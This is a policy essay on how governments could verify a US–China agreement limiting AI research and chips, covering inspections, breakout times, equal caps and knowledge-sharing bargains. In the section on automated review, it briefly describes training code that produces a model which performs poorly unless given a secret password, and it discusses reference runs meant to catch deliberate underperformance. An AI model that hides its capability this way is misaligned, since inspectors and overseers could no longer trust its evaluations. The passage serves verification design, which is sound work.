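Inspectors could examine the research behind a model as well as its test scores. Under an agreement, they might check that forbidden research has stopped, estimate how efficient a state's existing methods are, or adjust the limits on chips and training runs to match that estimate. Most published work deals only with checking that research has stopped, which would leave the leader's existing advantage in place.

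### Scher's list of mechanisms

Scher's June 2026 analysis lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify a ban on frontier AI research, but it does not settle which research they should ban.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Organisations that declare themselves high-risk | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, tests for unexplained capability gains |
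| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of experiments |
| Spread of AI systems, algorithms and data | 3 | Tighter security at AI companies |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI whistleblower might also reveal the secret method, so the state that received the tip could catch up as well as expose the violation.

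### Reading the training code

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read the code of medium-sized training runs and check it against a list of approved techniques. This mainly protects against a state that finds better methods in a small secret laboratory and then wants to use them on its large clusters, which inspectors watch. If inspectors catch every unfamiliar technique, the state cannot use its discoveries on most of its chips without openly breaking the agreement.

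Reviewers can recognise a technique as approved only if they know what it is. The leader would therefore have to either describe a secret method to get it onto the approved list, where the follower could copy it, or keep the method out of lawful runs and save it for a breakout.

Better data is harder to spot than a new algorithm. Scher notes that methods for proving which data went into a model need more research, and that it might be hard even to define a forbidden improvement in data. An agreement could limit AI-written text in training data, for instance, but that would not cover better selection of human text.

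### Questioning and watching researchers

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by letting inspectors question a facility's staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors but make it riskier to answer honestly.

An interviewer can reasonably ask whether someone worked on training methods after the ban, but how much compute the country's best method saves is a state secret. Even a cooperative researcher might estimate the savings incorrectly, because the gains from different methods overlap and do not simply multiply.

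Resident auditors would see more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations. An auditor who watched experiments every day could probably judge how good a laboratory's methods were, but would also learn many of those methods and take that knowledge home. Anthropic kept key evidence out of the public version of an American evaluator's report, so a foreign auditor would probably see much less. A state could also move its most sensitive work to a site without auditors.

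### Experiments on a few chips

Software on declared chips could look for forbidden experiments by checking power draw, memory use and which organisation is running the work. Scher warns that most realistic bans would be hard to enforce this way. Training may look different from inference, but a forbidden experiment can look much like a permitted one.

The experiments can also be very small. About half of the past innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than 8 H100 equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Suppose inspectors account for 99.9 percent of the computing time on 100,000 declared H100s. The unaccounted time equals 100 chips running full time, enough for 12 such projects at once. The larger tests that show which ideas work at scale are easier to detect.

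AI systems that do research would make hidden work easier. At the earlier rate of ten agents per H100, a cluster of 16 chips, which the draft would leave unregistered, could run 160 agents, but this would leave no chips for experiments. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project needs few human experts who might talk, so interviews and whistleblowers become less useful. But constantly monitoring AI workers raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring people.

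Inspectors could also look for the results of forbidden research. If nobody may train larger models or improve the methods, new models should be no more capable than earlier ones. An unexplained gain suggests that someone has broken a rule. Scher treats such a gain as a reason to investigate, not proof, because nobody can predict capability precisely from a model's compute and methods.

Scher's speculative guess is that 1 to 10 percent of research effort would continue under a criminal ban. If progress fell in proportion to effort, yearly efficiency gains would drop from 6-fold to 1.2-fold at most. The true rate could be higher, since a tenth of the researchers might produce more than a tenth of the progress. The guess also depends on credible enforcement, and a government running its own secret project would have no reason to prosecute the people in it.

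### What Oxford researchers consider verifiable

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led by researchers at Oxford, is more optimistic about computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even though they assume that methods will improve rapidly and that developers can spread training across many sites. They consider algorithms, data and personnel harder to govern than chips.

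This is consistent with Scher's greater uncertainty about research bans. A state can open a declared data centre to inspectors and account for what its chips are doing, but it can hardly prove that no team in the country is working on a better training method.

Harack and colleagues recommend combining checks. If a violator has a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another, it has a 1 percent chance of evading both, provided the two are independent. Checks for hidden training methods often would not be independent, because a state that never runs its best method on declared chips evades the code review, the chip monitoring and the capability tests all at once. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could still find the method, because they do not depend on what the state declares.

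### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. In their model, a state has no reason to cheat secretly on a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which a cheat would forfeit, and G is what the cheat gains by succeeding instead of being punished. The effort costs k, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from being detected, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

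The faster a secret effort can succeed, the more inspection it takes to deter one. If two states have equal numbers of chips, the one with better algorithms, talent or data could succeed sooner, so it has to be inspected more closely. But inspection can also reveal information that would help the other side in a conflict, which limits how much a state can safely allow. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than that, no deal is possible.

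Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections, and Britain feared these would reveal how depleted its military stocks were. Chips are more like the battleships, while training methods are more like the aircraft industry.

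In the 1990s Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Some of the sites the inspectors wanted to see held secrets about Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. By the same logic, a laboratory's refusal to show its code would be poor evidence that it was breaking an agreement.

Training methods are harder to inspect than most weapons because what inspectors want to measure is itself the secret. An inspection detailed enough to explain the leading state's advantage could give that advantage to the follower. At an air base, the secrets inspectors might discover are usually separate from the aircraft they came to count.

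Both states could be less secure if the follower gained all the leader's methods, even though that might seem fairer. The follower could then also break out too fast for its rival to stop it.

A neutral inspector could report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt the inspector's impartiality or fear that the rival's spies will infiltrate the inspections, as US spies reportedly did in Iraq. Domestic politics can also change a state's willingness to accept inspectors. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, sometimes with intensive verification.

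### Answers of yes or no

According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States devised a sensor for inspections under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The sensor would show inspectors whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. An AI system could similarly read all of the training code and report only whether the code broke a rule.

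Both governments would have to trust the computer that ran the review. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a chip that could run only code both sides had approved and hide the data from both. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Another option is attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the processor if someone tampers with it. They thought one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years, but expected most of the mechanisms they studied to take years to develop.

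Even with perfect hardware, yes-or-no answers reveal information. Harack and colleagues point out that a check for a particular algorithm reveals whether the inspected state uses it. Twenty well-chosen questions could distinguish about a million possible training recipes. The inspected state could refuse some questions, but it would need to see how the checks worked to judge which questions were harmless, and that knowledge would help it evade the checks.

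Automated review can also miss deliberate deception. Harack and colleagues describe training code that produces a model which performs poorly unless the user enters a secret password. Such a model could look unremarkable in tests even if a better training method had made it far more capable.

An inspector can report that code complies with the rules without revealing how efficient it is. A reviewer could instead report whether a method's compute multiplier exceeded 2, which would reveal part of the leader's advantage but not how to reproduce it. Even that answer would help the follower, as the release of o1 probably helped DeepSeek.

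### Counting effective compute

If inspectors could estimate each state's efficiency, an agreement could cap effective compute instead of chips. If the leader's methods were three times as efficient as the other state's, the leader would be allowed a third as many chips. The two states would have equal breakout times as long as the estimate was right.

In the next table, the leader's true multiplier is always 3 and only the inspectors' estimate changes. Methods improve 6-fold a year in both states, and the follower needs 10.2 months.

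| Estimated multiplier | Leader's chips, as a share of the follower's | Leader's breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 8.2 |
| 3 | 33% | 10.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 13.0 |

An estimate of 2 would still be useful, because it would lift the leader's breakout time above the six months its rivals need. An estimate of 5 would make the leader the slower state, so the leader would demand strong evidence before giving up any chips. Current capability tests cannot provide that evidence. In the earlier comparison, the measured gap was consistent with a multiplier anywhere from 1.2 to 13, which would justify giving the leader from 83 percent as many chips as the follower down to 8 percent.

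This system also gives states a reason to hide better methods. A state that declares one loses chips. If it hides the method instead, it gives up almost nothing, because it can use the extra chips to do its lawful work with older methods. Inspectors would report the table's estimate of 1 if the leader hid its advantage completely.

### Thresholds that fall as methods improve

A simpler approach is to keep one limit on training compute for everyone and lower it as training becomes more efficient. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which makes this possible, inspectors would evaluate the models from monitored runs, use the results to track any progress made despite the research ban, and adjust the limits.

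If progress is 6-fold a year, the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two to give the same protection. After about 2.6 years it would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP, which an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s can perform in about a week. If a research ban held progress to 1.2-fold a year, the same fall would take about 25 years. Checks on research can therefore be useful even if they do not measure the leader's advantage.

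Lowering a shared ceiling does not remove the leader's advantage. A ceiling low enough to make the leader's models safe would hold the follower's models even further below the danger level.

Outdated estimates are another weakness. If the latest estimate of efficiency is a year old and methods improve 6-fold a year, the ceiling is six times too high. A state that reports a discovery lowers its own ceiling, so it has a reason to hide the discovery and leave the method out of monitored runs.

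### Reference training runs

Harack and colleagues suggest testing a secret algorithm in small experiments on known data to estimate how its performance improves with compute. They would use the results to catch models that deliberately underperform. The illustration below adapts the test to compare two states.

Each state brings its training code to a facility that both have inspected. There it trains models on the same public text and chips, using 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Only each model's loss on newly written text leaves the building. A thousand H100s running at half speed would finish the largest run in under six hours.

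Suppose the leader's methods have a multiplier of 1.5 over the follower's at 10^20 FLOP and 3 at 10^22. If that trend continued, the multiplier would be 12 in a breakout run of 10^26 FLOP. But if each measurement could be 20 percent too high or too low, the extrapolation would range from 4 to 32. A reference run of 10^24 FLOP would narrow that range and take the same chips 23 days. Each state would also learn how its own secret methods worked at the largest scale the draft allows.

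If the states all trained on the same public text, the test would hide any advantage in data. Each state could therefore also train a known public algorithm on a sample of its own data, which Harack and colleagues propose as a way to check that the data is what the state claims. Testing reinforcement learning would require a shared set of tasks. Neither test would show how well a state's engineers can run a cluster of 100,000 chips.

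A state could bring an older method to a reference run and hide its best one. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that would store a digital fingerprint of each algorithm without revealing the code. If lawful training runs could use only registered code that had gone through a reference run, a state could not use a hidden method in its ordinary work. This would discourage states from hiding methods that help at every scale, but not methods that help only above the legal ceiling, since they could not use those lawfully anyway.

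## Whether equal caps would lock in the leader

India complained that the nuclear test ban would preserve some states' lead in weapons know-how, even though its rules applied equally to all. An equal chip cap might likewise preserve the leader's advantage, depending on how well a follower could catch up through research and copying alone.

### Why a lead might last

A developer with weak methods can make up for them with more chips, and an equal cap would rule this out. China has fewer chips than the United States today, so it would lose little at first, but it would give up the hope of having more later. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that China has several times the electricity generating capacity of the United States and produces more doctoral graduates in science and engineering. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*,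 a blog essay from November 2025, says that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and hopes to keep its models within one or two years of the American ones in the meantime. A cap that lasted more than ten years would stop China from turning its industrial strength into a larger number of chips.

A cap would also make secrets more valuable. If no state can have more chips than its rival, better methods, data and people are the only advantages left, so governments and companies would guard them more closely. The leader could also get more AI research out of each chip, which might let it improve faster.

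Some of the American advantage in methods comes from having more chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that laboratories with more compute run more experiments and so discover more improvements. An equal cap would remove this source of advantage, but the leader would keep everything it had already learned from its experiments.

### Why a lead might fade

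Copying takes less effort than discovery, and DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared only 130 days after OpenAI's first. Astral Codex Ten argues that most advances in the United States or China quickly spread to the other country or are stolen by it. Strange Loop Canon's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, disagrees with much of that essay but also expects that a true breakthrough would not stay secret for years. The leader also has to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. If the agreement limits the size of training runs, some of the leader's large-scale methods lose their value.

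China may also have learned to do more with fewer chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will look for compute-efficient algorithms, because these would make American chip controls matter less. Astral Codex Ten doubts that a shortage of chips has helped China become more efficient. It argues that researchers in both countries already work as hard as they can on efficiency, and that claims of a Chinese advantage usually come from miscounting chips.

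In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese developers were behind and estimated that they needed four times the compute. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training, and another factor of two to weaker data. DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months later, so his estimate is probably out of date. The 2025 comparisons of training compute are consistent with a twofold advantage for either side.

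A simple calculation shows how copying and faster research work against each other. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the leader's efficiency advantage, d the difference between the two states' research rates, and c the rate at which copying closes the gap. Then

dℓ/dt = d − cℓ,

and the advantage settles at e^(d/c). The table starts from a threefold advantage and shows what remains after two years.

| Time in which copying halves the follower's lag | Both improve 6-fold a year | Leader 12-fold, follower 6-fold | Level at which the unequal case settles |
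|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| One year | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Two years | 1.7 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| No copying | 3.0 | 12 | Grows without limit |

If both states do research at the same pace, even slow copying gradually removes the lead. A leader that does research faster keeps some advantage for as long as it stays faster, but the advantage becomes very large only if copying is slow. The DeepSeek case suggests that copying halves the lead in well under a year for methods whose results are public. Nobody has measured how long this takes for methods used only in unreleased models.

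### What equal chips would take from the United States

An equal cap would replace a very unequal distribution of computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American advantage at about 9 to 1 in late October. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published in Freedom Frequency two weeks later, gives roughly 7 to 1.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 support the lower figure. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all the AI chips ever sold at about 20 million H100 equivalents, and *Introducing the AI chip owners explorer* finds that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's capacity. That share comes to about 14 million. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China, about a third of the country's total, which implies that China had about 2 million.

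The ratio depends on what one counts. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. Counting chips by owner or location would miss these rented chips. Counting chips instead of computing power would make the gap look much smaller. CSIS projected 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones for the end of 2025, a ratio of about 3 to 1.

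The next table applies the 9 to 1 ratio to the breakout example. China needs 10.2 months throughout, methods improve 6-fold a year in both countries, and the cap equals China's current number of chips.

| American efficiency relative to Chinese | US breakout time today (months) | US breakout time at equal chips (months) | US head start today (months) | US head start at equal chips (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
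| 0.5 | 3.9 | 14.1 | 6.3 | China ahead by 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 4.9 |

China gains in every row. Even if American methods are three times as efficient, the cap nearly halves the American head start. If they are 1.6 times as efficient, about what the current three-month lag implies, China also becomes able to stop an American breakout, because the breakout would take longer than the six months needed for detection and response. A ratio of 7 to 1 would lengthen American breakout times by less than a month compared with today.

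It is hard to tell which row is right. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. If effective compute at the frontier grows 30-fold a year, as assumed earlier, and the 7 to 1 ratio also holds for training runs, that lead implies American methods are 0.8 to 1.8 times as efficient as Chinese ones. The three-month lag measured in December would imply they are only 0.3 times as efficient, which is hard to believe. The low figure probably reflects how much Chinese developers learn from American models and how many American chips serve customers instead of training new models.

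The level of the cap matters as much as whether it is equal. If both states could hold as many chips as the United States has now, and China filled its allowance, China's breakout time would fall from 10.2 months to 2.2. A state with a threefold lead would then have a head start of only 1.4 months, but neither state could stop the other. China also could not fill such an allowance soon without buying American chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China's most visible attempt to catch up is Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that it has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

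Planned spending suggests the gap in chips will keep growing for now. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend a little more than $53 billion over three years. For the next several years, China would probably be better off with equal chips than with no agreement, even if the American lead in methods lasted. An equal cap would hold China back only if its chip industry caught up while the agreement was in force.

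States with equal numbers of chips may still distribute them differently. CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. One objection Parrack lists to his own argument is that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. Suppose China put all its permitted chips into one project and the United States divided the same number equally among three companies. Each American company would have a third of the Chinese project's chips, which would cancel a threefold lead in methods. If the US government decided to break out, it could try to combine the companies' chips, but that might delay it by weeks or months.

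### Trading knowledge for restraint

The leader could give away some of its lead instead of protecting it. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader would share knowledge with a follower in return for a promise not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it for weapons.

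In the model, two states accumulate discoveries in AI. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which gives it a fixed chance of making a discovery. Any discovery that advances the frontier may be "transformative AI", which ends the race, giving the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Ordinary discoveries are valuable too, especially to a state that has them to itself.

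In the model, both states have the same chance of making a discovery, and one just starts with more knowledge, so the model is closer to a world with equal chips than to the present one.

Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to acting without an agreement, which usually means racing. The leader gives up some exclusive profits, but it is certain to reach transformative AI first and avoids accidents that the follower's research would have caused. The follower loses its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of tested technology for free.

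The deal can fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one numerical example, research succeeds 40 percent of the time and each frontier discovery has a 10 percent chance of being decisive. If the leader is two discoveries ahead, both states accept. If the leader is only one ahead, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers not to share because the follower poses little threat.

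Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It requires high stakes. When they reduce the penalty for losing from 4 units to 1, the leader refuses at every gap. It also requires ordinary discoveries to be fairly valuable. If these discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without receiving anything.

The American advantage in chips makes a Chinese victory less likely, so Washington has less reason to share. An equal cap would give it more reason to share, but would also make China less willing to stay out of the race. The model measures the gap in discoveries, not months, so it can't show whether a three-month lag is too small or too large.

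Paying the follower to stay out of the race may work less well than sharing knowledge with it. While the leader pays, its lead keeps growing, and eventually it can stop paying because the follower is too far behind to race. A follower that expects this will race earlier, while it still has a chance, so the leader may see no point in paying at all. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Under other assumptions, however, payment works and sharing does not.

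Stafford and Trager also examine what happens without reliable verification. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret. It may choose not to, because research is expensive, an accident could expose the secret work, and it receives the leader's older discoveries anyway. In another version, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. A missed delivery ends the deal, even if the leader has nothing left to share because of bad luck.

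These results hold only for some values of the model's parameters, and in each version only one state's behaviour is hidden. The bargain also becomes less reliable as transformative AI gets closer, because secret research becomes more tempting at the stage when a violation would matter most.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some historical support to the idea of trading access to technology for restraint. Several states that could have built nuclear weapons within about a decade insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology before they would give up that option, and the United States and the Soviet Union added this access to the treaty. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some scholars reject the view that the treaty was a trade. They also cite studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of these studies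 found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

### What sharing would do to dangerous capability

AI methods are even harder to divide into civilian and military ones, because a better way to train a lawful model is usually also a better way to train a forbidden one. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share everything it had discovered before a certain date. In the breakout example, a leader with a threefold advantage is 7.4 months ahead in methods. If it shared everything more than three months old, the follower's breakout time would fall from 10.2 months to 7.1. If the leader then had to stop the follower, it would have about a month to spare instead of four. The deal carries this risk because it holds only if the follower remains able to resume the race.

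The leader could instead let the follower use its models without explaining how it trained them. That would reveal less, although the follower might distil the models. Stafford and Trager treat such access as another form of compensation. It would probably have the same weakness as money, because the follower's own research would fall behind until the leader could safely withdraw the access.

In the model, the leader can also reach transformative AI, which is its main reward for sharing. An agreement that barred both states from that capability would remove the reward. The leader would then share only if it placed enough value on the other benefits, such as fewer accidents and a rival with less reason to break out of the agreement.

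### Who wants equality

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. If methods become 6 times as efficient each year, a lead of that size with equal chips would require American methods to be 6 to 36 times as efficient as Chinese ones. Anthropic writes that without limits on China's access to American chips, China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's position to religious dogma and accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

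Under an equal cap, the United States would give up its advantage in chips, which some people who want to slow AI also want to keep. Parrack argues that the country has room to slow frontier development because its main strength is its 9 to 1 lead in chips, not a few months of research. David Feith of the Hudson Institute also expects compute to be decisive.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits of any kind. They expect American courts and institutions to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party prevents enforcement in China. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They think China favours arms control because it is behind and would benefit if others slowed down.

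The smuggling estimates support Dodge and Hochberg's view that chips can cross borders unnoticed. But smugglers have to get past export controls, not the data centre inspections that a treaty would allow, and large clusters are hard to hide. They also want the United States to deny China chips unilaterally, which would require it to track many of the same chips.

A larger gap in methods would give the follower more reason to cheat, but it would also have to hide more chips to catch up. If the leader's methods were three times as efficient, the follower would need three times as many chips to match it, so it would have to hide twice as many as it declared. If the gap were 1.6-fold, it would have to hide only 60 percent as many as it declared.

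Advocates of a mutual halt care less about who is ahead. Scher and colleagues want to stop both countries before either builds a superintelligence, and Astral Codex Ten notes that most people who want a pause want one that includes China. Interest in coordination has also grown inside the industry. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The institute recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

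Chinese officials talk more about access to AI than about equal limits on it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes technological monopolies. At a conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and, according to Dodge and Hochberg, technology sharing. These statements fit a knowledge-sharing bargain better than a cap that leaves American methods secret.

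China has been more specific about equality in nuclear weapons. When the Trump administration wanted China to join arms talks in 2020, Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would join the next day if the United States were "ready to come down to the Chinese level". He added that he did not expect this to happen. A chip cap at China's present level would require the United States to make a similar reduction, and China would still have to accept inspectors.

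War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A government has little reason to offer equal caps if it is sure of staying ahead, or to accept them if it knows it can never catch up. One government might therefore leave the agreement if inspections measured the efficiency gap precisely.
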